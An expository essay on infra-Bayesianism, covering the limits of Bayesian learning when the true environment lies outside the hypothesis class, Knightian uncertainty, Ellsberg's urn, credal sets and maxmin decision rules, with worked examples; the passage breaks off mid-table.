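# Non-realizability and Knightian uncertainty: the case for infra-Bayesian world models

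## Bayesian learning, realizability and Knightian uncertainty

A Bayesian learner forms expectations about an unknown process by giving weights to a set of hypotheses and adjusting those weights as observations come in. This method has strong mathematical guarantees when one of the hypotheses is true. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to get comparable guarantees when none of them is true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proposed it in 2020 in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. By their account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote them up and fleshed out the proofs.

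The theory grew out of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want. Most of the ideas it builds on are older and come from statistics and economics.

### Environments, hypotheses and one update

Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) uses the running example of a bird in front of several levers. The bird steps on a lever (its action) and then sees either seeds or no seeds (its observation). The environment produces the observations. Formally, it is a function that takes the history (the finite sequence of past actions and observations) and the next action, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. This distribution can depend on earlier actions. For example, a lever might give seeds every time after a rest, but only half the time if the bird has just used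 it. The observations can also be independent of the agent's actions, as coin flips are. The bird's policy is a rule that maps each history to an action or to probabilities for actions.

A hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses about the environment that a learner can entertain. The prior is the weight that the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing anything, and the weights add up to one. The posterior is the same set of weights after some evidence. Averaging all the hypotheses with these weights yields a single predictor, the Bayesian mixture. If $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $\nu$, and $\nu(x)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to a sequence of observations $x$, then the mixture $\xi$ and the posterior weights are

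$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x), \qquad w(\nu\mid x)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

So a hypothesis gains weight exactly when it gave the data a higher probability than the mixture did.

A learner can use Bayes' rule to infer which of two coins is being tossed. Coin A lands heads with probability 3/4 and coin B with probability 1/4. Someone picks one of them out of sight and tosses it repeatedly, and the learner gives each coin a prior weight of 1/2. Before the first toss, the mixture of the two coins gives heads a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, coin A's weight rises to (1/2 × 3/4) ÷ 1/2 = 3/4, coin B's falls to 1/4, and the forecast of heads on the next toss rises to 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. A second head raises coin A's weight to 9/10 and the forecast to 7/10. Each head triples the odds in favour of coin A and each tail divides them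 by three, so a head followed by a tail leaves the weights unchanged.

Because the update only multiplies weights, a weight of zero stays at zero. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a learner that starts by ruling out a true hypothesis will never accept it, whatever the evidence. Our two-coin learner cannot conclude that the coin is fair, even after a million tosses split evenly between heads and tails.

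A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is in the hypothesis class, and non-realizable otherwise. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a positive probability. If the class is countable, the learner can give every member positive probability, and the prior then has a grain of truth exactly when the problem is realizable. But as Gelb notes in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, no-free-lunch theorems prevent a learner from treating every conceivable environment as possible at the outset, so the class must leave some out.

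The grain of truth matters because it puts a lower bound on the mixture's probabilities. The mixture $\xi(x)$ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$, where $\mu$ is the true environment. Hence $\xi(x)\ge w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$ for every finite sequence $x$. In the example, the mixture gives any run of tosses at least half the probability that the true coin gives it. Much of the theory of Bayesian prediction follows from this inequality.

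### What a grain of truth guarantees

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic convergence theorem in 1962: if the prior has a grain of truth, then with probability one the learner's forecasts of the future, given everything seen so far, approach the forecasts of someone who knows the true environment. In the formal version in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), the total variation distance between the two forecasts goes to zero. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, including events that concern the infinite future. Leike's example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If it is true, a learner with a grain of truth becomes arbitrarily confident of it, although at any given time it has seen only finitely many ravens.

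The theorem requires absolute continuity, which is a little weaker than a grain of truth. It means that any event to which the learner gives probability zero must also have probability zero in the true environment. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, so the condition can't be relaxed much further. On the Bayesian interpretation that *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) examines, the theorem concerns what one forecaster believes about her future agreement with another, and linking it to reality requires a further argument.

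A more practical limit is that convergence holds only along the path that the agent actually follows. Give the bird two levers. It knows that the first pays out half the time. The second pays out either 90% of the time (prior weight 0.2) or 10% of the time (prior weight 0.8), which averages to 26%. A famished bird that cares only about the very next seed will step on the first lever, and will go on doing so forever, because nothing it sees bears on the second. Its forecasts about the lever it uses are perfect. Its estimate for the other lever stays at 26%, even if the truth is 90%. The prior had a grain of truth all along, and the theorem holds; it just has no bearing on actions the bird never tries. (A more patient bird might find a few experiments worthwhile. That depends on its patience and its prior, though, and merging alone does not guarantee it.)

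Regret measures this loss as the shortfall of a policy or predictor against the best one in a stated comparison. For policies, Gelb compares against the optimal policy for the environment. If the second lever gives a seed 90% of the time, the famished bird expects 5 seeds from ten steps where an informed bird expects 9, so its regret is 4 seeds. Bayesian regret averages regret over the prior. In the other possible environment the first lever is better and the regret is zero, so the Bayesian regret is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.8 seeds.

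Learning cannot remove some regret. Gelb illustrates this with HeavenHell, an environment from Marcus Hutter in which an agent that first goes left suffers no loss ever after, and one that first goes right suffers the maximum loss at every step. If an agent gives this environment a weight of 0.4 and a version with left and right swapped a weight of 0.6, its best choice is to go right, which still carries a 40% chance of maximum loss forever. The agent then learns immediately which environment it is in, but can no longer change its losses. An action with bad consequences that no later action can undo is called a trap. Realizability ensures good forecasts along the agent's path, but a bound on regret needs further assumptions about exploration and traps.

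For pure prediction, where there are no actions to regret, the usual measure is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to what happened. With base 2, the unit is the bit. The loss is 1 bit for an outcome with a forecast probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, and infinite for zero. In the coin example, the mixture assigned two heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 5/8 = 5/16, a log loss of about 1.68 bits. Coin A assigned them 9/16, a loss of about 0.83 bits, so the mixture's regret against coin A is about 0.85 bits. This regret can never exceed 1 bit, however long the tossing goes on, because the mixture always assigns the data at least half of coin A's probability, and halving a probability adds exactly 1 bit of loss. With a prior weight of 1/1024 on the true hypothesis, the upper bound would be 10 bits.

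### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urn

All of this assumes that the learner can assign a probability to every hypothesis. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight doubted that people always can. He used "risk" for situations with measurable probabilities, such as a roulette wheel, and "uncertainty" for situations without them. Under Knightian uncertainty, there are no grounds for assigning a single probability, which is different from assigning one with low confidence.

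Daniel Ellsberg turned the distinction into a test. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You bet on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, and you get 100 dollars if you win and nothing otherwise. Would you rather bet on red or on black? Would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

The most common answers are red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Each seems sensible alone, but no prior is consistent with both. Let $p_R$, $p_B$ and $p_Y$ be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring red to black means $p_R>p_B$. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means $p_B+p_Y>p_R+p_Y$, and so $p_B>p_R$. Risk aversion about money cannot explain the pattern, because there are only two possible payoffs. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg concluded that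 no probabilities, even approximate ones, would explain such choices as the maximisation of expected utility, but that the behaviour was nonetheless "deliberate and orderly".

His evidence was informal. He put the bets to colleagues as hypothetical questions and gave them time to reconsider. Some gave answers that fit a single prior, but others broke the rules and stood by their answers, including, by his account, Leonard Savage, who had proposed those rules as axioms.

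A Bayesian can answer the urn problem by spreading her prior evenly over the possible compositions, which gives black a probability of 1/3 and makes her indifferent within both pairs of bets. But she cannot express the difference between the 1/3 for red, which she gets by counting balls, and the 1/3 for black, which she gets from symmetry and ignorance. The central philosophical question is whether that difference should affect anyone's choices, and the popularity of the common answers does not settle it.

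To distinguish the two, let $\lambda$ be the probability of black and allow every distribution $(\tfrac13,\ \lambda,\ \tfrac23-\lambda)$ over red, black and yellow with $\lambda$ between 0 and 2/3. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any of these distributions gives it, and the upper probability is the largest.

| Event | Probability | Lower | Upper | Worst case for the bettor |
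|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | any composition |
| Black | λ | 0 | 2/3 | no black balls |
| Red or yellow | 1 − λ | 1/3 | 1 | no yellow balls |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | any composition |

Someone who ranks bets by their lower probabilities prefers red to black (1/3 against 0) and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3), as people commonly do. No single prior could produce both preferences, because it would have to use the same probability of black for every bet. The lower probabilities come from different compositions, and the last column shows that the worst one for a bet on black is the opposite of the worst one for a bet on "red or yellow".

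### Credal sets and their ancestry

The set of distributions in the urn example is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief. "Closed" means that the set contains its limit points, including the two extremes where the urn has no black balls or no yellow balls. "Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them. The urn has only 61 possible compositions, and convexity adds the points on the line between them. Adding these points doesn't change the minimum expected payoff, because expected payoff is linear in $\lambda$ and so reaches its minimum at one end of the line.

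The lower expectation of a payoff $f$ over a credal set $C$ extends the lower probability to arbitrary payoffs:

$$\underline{E}_C[f]=\min_{P\in C}E_P[f].$$

A ticket that pays 100 dollars on red has a lower expectation of 33.33 dollars, while the equivalent tickets on black and on yellow each have a lower expectation of zero. But holding both the black and the yellow ticket has a lower expectation of 66.67 dollars, because no composition of the urn is bad for both. Ordinary expected values add, but the lower expectation of two bets together can exceed the sum of their separate lower expectations, so hedging can raise it.

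Choosing the option with the highest lower expectation is called the maxmin rule. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it its standard form in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), where they derived it from axioms about preferences, much as Savage had done for ordinary expected utility. The urn example doesn't require this rule. Ellsberg favoured a milder one, which averages the worst case with a best estimate and also yields the common choices. He also knew people who consistently preferred the unknown odds, which maxmin rules out, and he thought them no less reasonable.

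Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) is the other main ancestor. Walley based a general theory of inference on lower and upper expectations, and interpreted the lower expectation of a gamble as the highest price a person is willing to pay for it. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* on nLab, a mathematics wiki, places Kosoy and Appel's work in this tradition, as a theory of reinforcement learning for agents whose model class may not contain the truth. Unlike an urn, a learning agent's environment may react to everything the agent does. Kosoy and Appel generalise the credal set to what they call an infradistribution in order to handle such environments and update beliefs about them consistently.

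## The argument that Bayesian agents fail when the truth is outside their hypotheses

For an agent that acts in the real world, Kosoy and Gelb argue, non-realizability is the normal condition. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The world is more complex than any agent in it, because it contains the agent and much else besides.
2. An agent cannot hold a perfect model of a world that contains itself. Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this irreflexivity.
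3. So the true environment is never in the agent's hypothesis class.
4. The guarantees of Bayesian learning assume that it is.

"Complex" here refers to computational complexity, the amount of computing needed to work out what happens. If the argument is right, the guarantees do not cover any real agent.

Kosoy gave two reasons for irreflexivity in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. First, an agent that consults a perfect model of itself could always prove the model wrong by doing the opposite of what it predicts, which is a paradox. Second, a Bayesian agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it must do more computing than any one of them requires and is too big to fit into its own hypothesis class. Bayesian agents therefore have what Kosoy calls "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they give this claim a probability of one and no evidence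 can lower it.

Making the agent more powerful does not help. Kosoy and Appel give the example of Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that mixes all computable hypotheses. Running it would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops. None of the predictor's hypotheses describes a world with such a device.

An agent needs a model of itself when its inner workings affect what happens next. The bird in front of the levers doesn't need one, because its environment takes the bird's actions as inputs, so a hypothesis about levers can leave open how the bird picks one. But an AI system runs on hardware that other things in the world can alter, and it may rewrite its own code. It may also meet agents that predict it. Gelb illustrates the last case with Omega, a powerful predictor common in decision theory thought experiments. Suppose that Omega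 can model Bob perfectly. To model Omega perfectly, Bob would have to reproduce Omega's model of him, and so hold a perfect model of himself, which irreflexivity rules out.

In the comments on Gelb's post, Pathak questioned whether the complexity of the hypotheses is what matters, since a learner can sometimes find out which hypothesis is true without simulating any of them. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every graph (a set of points, some joined by lines). The learner knows that the function returns either the size of the largest clique, meaning the largest set of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest set in which no two points are joined. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either number for large graphs. But a learner that can choose its own graphs can identify the function with one query, by submitting $n$ points with every pair joined.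 The largest clique has size $n$ and the largest unjoined set has size 1, so the answer shows which function it is.

Kosoy replied that this was true but didn't matter much. She argued that, outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. For the real world to be realizable, someone would have to be able to specify, in practice, a class that an agent could feasibly learn and that contained an exact description of the universe. She finds this extremely implausible.

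I think most readers will find it implausible too, but the reply weakens the argument a little, because the truth now falls outside the class partly due to a judgement about which classes are practical, not due to logic alone. However, Pathak's learner has achieved less than it seems. It has identified the function it faces but still can't compute the function's value for the next large graph, which an agent that acts on its forecasts needs.

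If the truth is never in the hypothesis class, the agent loses a guarantee, but it may still do well. Showing that Bayesian agents actually fail therefore requires examples.

### Coin flips that no bias describes

Gelb starts with a learner that watches an endless series of coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent, that they share one unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. After $s$ heads in $n$ flips, its probability of heads on the next flip is

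$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin really does have a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it.

Suppose heads and tails strictly alternate. The learner never learns the pattern, because none of its hypotheses contains one, and its predicted probability of heads settles at 1/2. This is the best approximation in its hypothesis class, and it is harmless for most purposes.

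In the other sequence, each run is twice as long as the one before: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. Take the end of a run of length $L$. The earlier runs of the same outcome had lengths $L/4$, $L/16$ and so on, so this outcome has come up about $L(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots)=\tfrac43L$ times. The total number of flips is about $L(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots)=2L$. The learner's probability for the outcome is therefore about

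$$\frac{\tfrac43L}{2L}=\frac23,$$

and the outcome then fails to appear even once in the next $2L$ flips. After the first 7 flips, for example, the learner has seen 5 heads and gives heads a probability of 6/9. Eight tails follow. It has now seen 10 tails in 15 flips, so it gives tails 11/17, or about 0.65, and 16 heads follow.

The learner corrects itself during each run, but it keeps favouring the old outcome for about the first third. Each run is twice as long as the one before, so the period of error also about doubles each time. It lasts 5 flips in the run of 16 and 341 in the run of 1,024, so more data never fixes the problem.

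It is less clear that the learner does badly overall. Its log loss, a measure with guarantees that hold even under non-realizability, averages about 0.92 bits per flip on the doubling runs and 1 bit on the alternating flips. By this measure, it does better on the sequence meant to show its failure. However, its forecasts never settle, and they lean furthest towards an outcome just before a run of that outcome ends. This would ruin someone who saved their largest bets for the end of each run, but someone who bet the same small amount on every flip would hardly notice.

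### When the posterior settles on the nearest hypothesis

Statisticians call a hypothesis class misspecified if it leaves out the truth, and they have studied how the posterior behaves in such cases since at least the 1960s. They usually measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with the hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. Suppose one hypothesis loses 0.1 bits less per observation than another. After 1,000 observations it is ahead by 100 bits, which multiplies its odds against the other by $2^{100}$. So we would expect the posterior to concentrate on the nearest hypothesis even if every hypothesis is wrong, as it does with the alternating flips.

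This reasoning can fail if there is no single nearest hypothesis. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a limited set of hypotheses, but that this set can have several members and the posterior need not converge within it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give a simple example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. A learner considers two hypotheses about a fair coin, that its probability of heads is 0.8 and that it is 0.2. Each head multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by 100 or more about a third of the time. The learner then favours one hypothesis by odds of at least $4^{100}$ to 1, although both are equally wrong, and with enough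 further tosses it will favour the other just as strongly.

If the real coin lands heads 60% of the time, the posterior eventually settles on the 0.8 coin, though more slowly than if 0.8 were the true probability. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends this kind of result to very large classes of hypotheses. When the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth, provided the prior and the size of the class meet certain conditions.

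An agent's observations are rarely independent, however. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, allowed them to depend on one another in complicated ways. Let $h(\theta)$ be the rate per observation at which hypothesis $\theta$ falls behind the truth in log loss, and $h(\Theta)$ the lowest rate that the class can reach or approach. Under his assumptions, the posterior density of $\theta$ after $t$ observations shrinks roughly as

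$$e^{-t\,[h(\theta)-h(\Theta)]},$$

so any hypothesis that falls behind faster than necessary loses its weight exponentially. He also bounded the error of the Bayesian mixture's forecasts. In the long run, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of the gap between two distributions) between its forecast of the next observation and the true probabilities is at most $h(\Theta)$. If the class comes close to the truth, the forecasts do as well.

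Shalizi illustrates this with a source that produces 1s only in blocks of even length, separated by 0s. The learner's hypotheses are Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of previous symbols. None of them is right, because a block of 1s can be longer than any fixed memory, but chains with longer memories get ever closer. The posterior therefore keeps moving to chains with longer memories, and every chain eventually loses its weight. The forecasts still converge to the true probabilities. However, every chain in the class allows the sequence 010, so the learner never rules it out, even though the source cannot produce it.

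This result is fairly reassuring for a Bayesian, and Kosoy and Appel describe it as the best non-realizable result for passive inference that they found. But it requires strong assumptions, mainly that each hypothesis's average log loss, relative to the truth, converges. This fails on the doubling runs, where the share of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and the average log loss of every bias except 1/2 swings with it. Other assumptions concern how well the prior fits the process that generates the data, and Shalizi sees no way, with his techniques, to guarantee convergence by conditions on the prior alone. On AXRP, Kosoy acknowledged that guarantees exist for ergodic environments, which are roughly those that settle into a stationary distribution. She thinks realistic environments are not like this, because physical systems settle at thermodynamic equilibrium and everything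 interesting happens before they reach it.

A Bayesian learner can go wrong even when the data are independent and come from a fixed source. Grünwald and van Ommen tested Bayesian learners on a standard statistical task, predicting a number from a list of other numbers with a linear formula. The learner could choose among formulas with up to 50 variables, including the correct formula, which had four. Under all its hypotheses, the random noise was equally large everywhere. In fact, half of the data points had no noise and sat exactly at zero, which made them easy to predict, and the rest were noisier than average.

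They did the opposite. The posterior favoured formulas with far too many variables, and up to about 100 data points its squared error was roughly three times that of the best formula. It recovered in the end, but when the learner could use up to 100 variables, the recovery took much longer. If the noise really was equal everywhere, the extra variables made no difference. The results suggest that a learner with infinitely many variables would never recover, although the experiments cannot prove this. (Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that it can happen in a more artificial classification problem.)

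This happens because a mixture of wrong hypotheses can behave quite unlike any of its members. This mixture was very confident at the easy points, which made its log loss lower than that of the best single hypothesis, but it predicted the average poorly elsewhere. Grünwald and van Ommen got much better results by making the learner update more slowly, at a rate learned from the data. They admit that they picked their example to cause problems, and it is still unknown whether real data often behave like this.

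These learners only observe. A learner that acts also influences what it observes, and Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that the actions of a misspecified Bayesian sometimes never converge.

### A policy with a failure mode

An example with an agent that acts shows more directly that a guarantee inside the hypothesis class implies little about what happens outside it. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, considers an agent with two actions. Whatever the agent observes, the bad action gives a loss of 1 and the good action gives no loss. The hypothesis class consists of bandits, environments where each observation depends only on the action just taken, as with a row of slot machines.

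The agent's policy is to start with the bad action and keep taking it as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. As soon as the pattern breaks, the agent switches permanently to the good action.

This policy does very well on every hypothesis in the class. If the bad action gives 0 and 1 with equal probability, the pattern has an even chance of breaking at each step, so the expected number of bad actions is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$. The least favourable bandit raises this only to about 2.2. Over 1,000 steps, the agent's average regret is close to zero, and it shrinks as the number of steps grows. But in an environment whose observations do alternate, the agent takes the bad action all 1,000 times. Adding a little noise to the environment wouldn't fix this, because one can write the policy to tolerate some exceptions to the pattern.

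The obvious remedy is to add the alternating sequence to the class. Matolcsi does so by moving to a much larger class, that of environments with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. A two-state machine can produce alternating observations, so any policy that learns this class must handle them. But such a policy can still fail on other sequences, such as the one that has a 1 in every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else. Every finite-state machine of this kind gives a long stretch of this sequence a tiny probability, so a policy can do badly on it while adding almost nothing to its regret on the class.

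One could add this sequence to the class, and then the next one, and each addition would protect the agent against what it adds. But if irreflexivity holds, the class has to stop short of the agent's own complexity, so it always leaves something out. This matters because a sequence can be orderly and common in the real environment even though every hypothesis in the class assigns it a very low probability. If only random strings were left out, the agent would have a negligible chance of meeting the particular one that triggers the failure.

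Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, and it is unclear why anyone would build an agent with such a policy. But one counterexample is enough to show that low regret inside a class does not always bring good performance outside it, which matters to someone who wants a proof of good behaviour. The example is weaker evidence about how agents would behave in practice.

It also has little bearing on a strictly Bayesian agent, which follows the best policy for its prior, not just one with low regret. Suppose the agent is certain its actions don't affect its observations, and at least one hypothesis with positive weight gives every finite sequence nonzero probability. Matolcsi shows that the best policy then never takes an action that is worse whatever happens, so it doesn't fail in this way. This guarantee no longer holds once the class includes environments that respond to actions.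 With certain priors, a run of false promises in Morse code can then keep even the best policy on the worse action for much of the agent's life.

### Omega's bets

The last case is aimed at agents who maximise expected value under a single probability distribution. In Gelb's version, Omega chooses which of two yes-no questions to ask Bob, and for each the probability of "yes" is 1/2. Bob can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or refuse to bet. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong.

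Bob makes what Gelb calls a normal causality assumption: his bet has no influence on the true answer. He gives himself an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain

$$\tfrac12\times1.10-\tfrac12\times1=0.05$$

dollars per bet, and he accepts. But Omega is good at predicting both the answers and Bob, and asks him whichever question he will get wrong, if there is one. Suppose that the answers are independent and that Bob would bet "yes" on both questions.

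| Answer to question 1 | Answer to question 2 | Omega asks | Bob's result (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | +1.10 |
| yes | no | question 2 | −1.00 |
| no | yes | question 1 | −1.00 |
| no | no | either | −1.00 |

The four rows are equally likely, so Bob is right only a quarter of the time and his true expectation is

$$\tfrac14\times1.10-\tfrac34\times1=-0.475$$

dollars per bet. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, the traditional name for a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Strictly speaking, Bob can win any single round. Over 100 rounds, though, he should expect to be down 47.50 dollars, and the chance that he comes out ahead is negligible.

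Even if Bob notices that he keeps losing, this doesn't help him as long as he holds on to the causality assumption. Let $p$ be his probability that the answer to the current question is "yes". The better of his two bets has an expected value of $2.1\times\max(p,1-p)-1$, which is at least 0.05 for any $p$, so he always finds a bet worth taking. If a long string of losses leads him to revise $p$ and change sides, Omega foresees that too.

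Bob could get back to an even chance of winning by tossing a coin that Omega could not predict. But he never expects to do better by tossing one, because one of the two plain bets always looks at least as good to him. An agent also can't count on having such a coin, and Kosoy and Appel avoid assuming a source of randomness hidden from the rest of the world.

A better Bayesian reply is to drop the causality assumption. Bob can include the hypothesis that, whichever way he bets, he will be wrong three times out of four. Formally this is an ordinary hypothesis in which the result depends on the action, as with the bird's levers. Each loss multiplies the odds of this hypothesis against an even chance by 1.5, and each win halves them. If these are Bob's only two hypotheses and he starts with a weight of 1/1000 on the pessimistic one, he will typically start refusing after about three dozen bets,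 having lost about 17 dollars. So a Bayesian can escape this particular Omega if the right hypothesis is in the class.

To treat his losses as an effect of his betting, Bob has to believe that a bet on "no" tends to turn the answer into "yes", even though the facts are already settled and Omega has already made its choice when he bets. If one of the questions were whether it rained on his fields last night, and he wanted rain, this belief would give him a reason to bet against it. He would forecast his winnings correctly but be wrong about why he loses, and an agent that relies on such a belief in other decisions may choose badly.

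Gelb contrasts Bob with Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian. Ingrid also gives each answer a probability of 1/2, but she doesn't commit to a single view of how Omega chooses. Her belief is a credal set containing every joint distribution over answers and choices that Bob might have picked. Whatever bets she plans to make, the set includes a distribution in which Omega chooses the question that defeats them, with an expected value of −0.475 dollars. Refusing is worth zero under every distribution in the set. Ingrid judges each option by its worst case, so she refuses from the first round, without having to lose repeatedly first or believe that her bets change the answers. She would also refuse if Omega chose the questions by tossing a coin, and would then pass up 5 cents a round.

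## How infra-Bayesian hypotheses, decisions and updates work

Ingrid's belief about Omega fixes the odds of each answer but leaves open how Omega chooses between the questions. Every infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a law, similarly constrains some features of the environment and leaves the rest open.

Kosoy and Appel give the example of an environment that outputs an endless sequence of bits, about which the agent suspects only that every even-numbered bit is 0. The corresponding law is the set of all probability distributions over infinite sequences under which this is certain. The odd-numbered bits are fair coin flips in one of these distributions, all 1 in another, and in others they follow rules that no computer could work out. The set is convex, because any average of two such distributions also makes every even-numbered bit 0 with certainty. It is also closed, so it is a credal set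 like the one for Ellsberg's urn, but over whole histories instead of single draws.

A Bayesian who notices the zeros still has to assign a probability to every pattern of odd bits, but the law leaves those probabilities open. The law is true whenever the real distribution is in the set, however complicated the odd bits are. This is the proposed way around non-realizability, because an agent too small to describe its world exactly may still be able to describe some of the world's regularities exactly. Several laws can also be true at once, whereas at most one complete probability distribution can be. For example, an environment whose even bits are all 0 also satisfies the law that every fourth bit is 0.

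When an agent acts, the distribution over histories depends on both its policy and the environment. A law $\Lambda$ therefore assigns to each policy $\pi$ a credal set $\Lambda(\pi)$ of the distributions over histories that could result from following $\pi$. Different sets of environments can amount to the same belief, so a law is not defined as a set of environments. For example, suppose one environment always produces outcome 0 and another always produces outcome 1. Adding a third, in which the outcome copies the agent's action, does not change the belief, because the agent sees the same outcome as in the first environment if it takes action 0 and the same outcome as in the second if it takes action 1.

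### Choosing a policy against Murphy

Let $U$ be the total reward of a history, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy under a law is its lower expectation,

$$V_\Lambda(\pi)=\min_{P\in\Lambda(\pi)}E_P[U],$$

and the agent picks the policy with the highest value. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) has a picture for the minimum: it is as if an adversary selected a distribution out of the set. Kosoy and Appel call this adversary Murphy. Murphy knows the agent's policy and picks the worst distribution that the law permits, but has no say in how chance then turns out. If a law includes a fair coin, the coin stays fair.

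Suppose the agent has to guess each bit of the sequence in turn. Under the law of even zeros, it can be sure of every even bit, but Murphy can make every guess about an odd bit wrong. Over 100 bits, the best policies therefore guarantee 50 correct guesses. If the odd bits come from a fair coin, the agent will get about 75 right. A policy's value is the minimum it guarantees rather than a prediction of its score, and the agent does better than that minimum whenever the bits aren't chosen adversarially.

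Whether an agent can learn anything under a law depends on when Murphy has to make its choices. For example, an agent might have to guess a long series of coin flips. If Murphy must fix the coin's bias before the first flip, the agent can always guess the side that has come up more often so far, and in the long run it will get at least about half the flips right whatever the bias. If the law lets Murphy choose a new bias before every flip, no deterministic policy guarantees even one correct guess, because past flips don't help predict the next one.

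*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements a case of this second kind. An agent chooses between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. At every step, an unknown mechanism sets the probability that arm 1 gives a 1 to between 0.3 and 0.7, and the probability for arm 2 to between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst case is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. Even a long record of better rewards from arm 1 would not change this choice, because under this law the mechanism could lower arm 1's probability to 0.3 as soon as the agent switched.

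A Bayesian needs a prior over the intervals to choose an arm. Each Bayesian agent in this experiment was certain of one corner of the permitted region. An agent certain of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 pulls arm 1, which might really yield only 0.3. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would pull arm 2, just as the infra-Bayesian agent does. The experiment therefore shows that the infra-Bayesian agent can do without a choice of prior here, but not that a sensible prior would have led to a worse choice.

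### A prior over laws

Murphy's freedom is limited to what each law leaves open. Across laws, the agent holds an ordinary prior, with weights $w_i$ that add up to one, and the value of a policy is the weighted average

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i \min_{P\in\Lambda_i(\pi)}E_P[U].$$

So the agent has both kinds of uncertainty at once. Murphy picks a distribution from each law but cannot touch the weights.

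Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1/2 to the law of even zeros and 1/2 to a law that leaves every bit open. Guessing 0 for the second bit has a value of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, and guessing 1 has a value of zero. The open law contributes zero to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. Neither does any other law under which all policies have the same value, so the agent is less pessimistic than the phrase "worst case" suggests.

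The meaning of the weights is less obvious. In a Bayesian prior, a weight is the probability that a hypothesis is the true one, which is awkward when several laws can be true together. One interpretation starts with a Bayesian prior over complete descriptions of the environment that are too complicated to compute with, and replaces each description with a law that keeps only its manageable features. Another treats a law's weight as the importance of doing well if that law holds, and gives less weight to complicated laws, which take longer to learn. Neither interpretation determines a single correct prior, but ordinary Bayesianism has the same problem.

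If the agent has no grounds for assigning weights to two sets, it can combine them by taking their union instead. In the first section's example, coin A lands heads with probability 3/4 and coin B with probability 1/4. Under an equal mixture of the two, a ticket that pays a dollar on heads is worth 50 cents. Under the union, which keeps both distributions as possibilities, the ticket is worth only 25 cents, its value if the coin is B.

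The same operations work on sets with more than one member. In the following table, law 1 fixes the probability of heads at 3/4, and law 2 allows any value from 0 to 1/4. The last row includes the points needed to make the union convex.

| Belief | Probability of heads | Value of a $1 ticket on heads | Value of a $1 ticket on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
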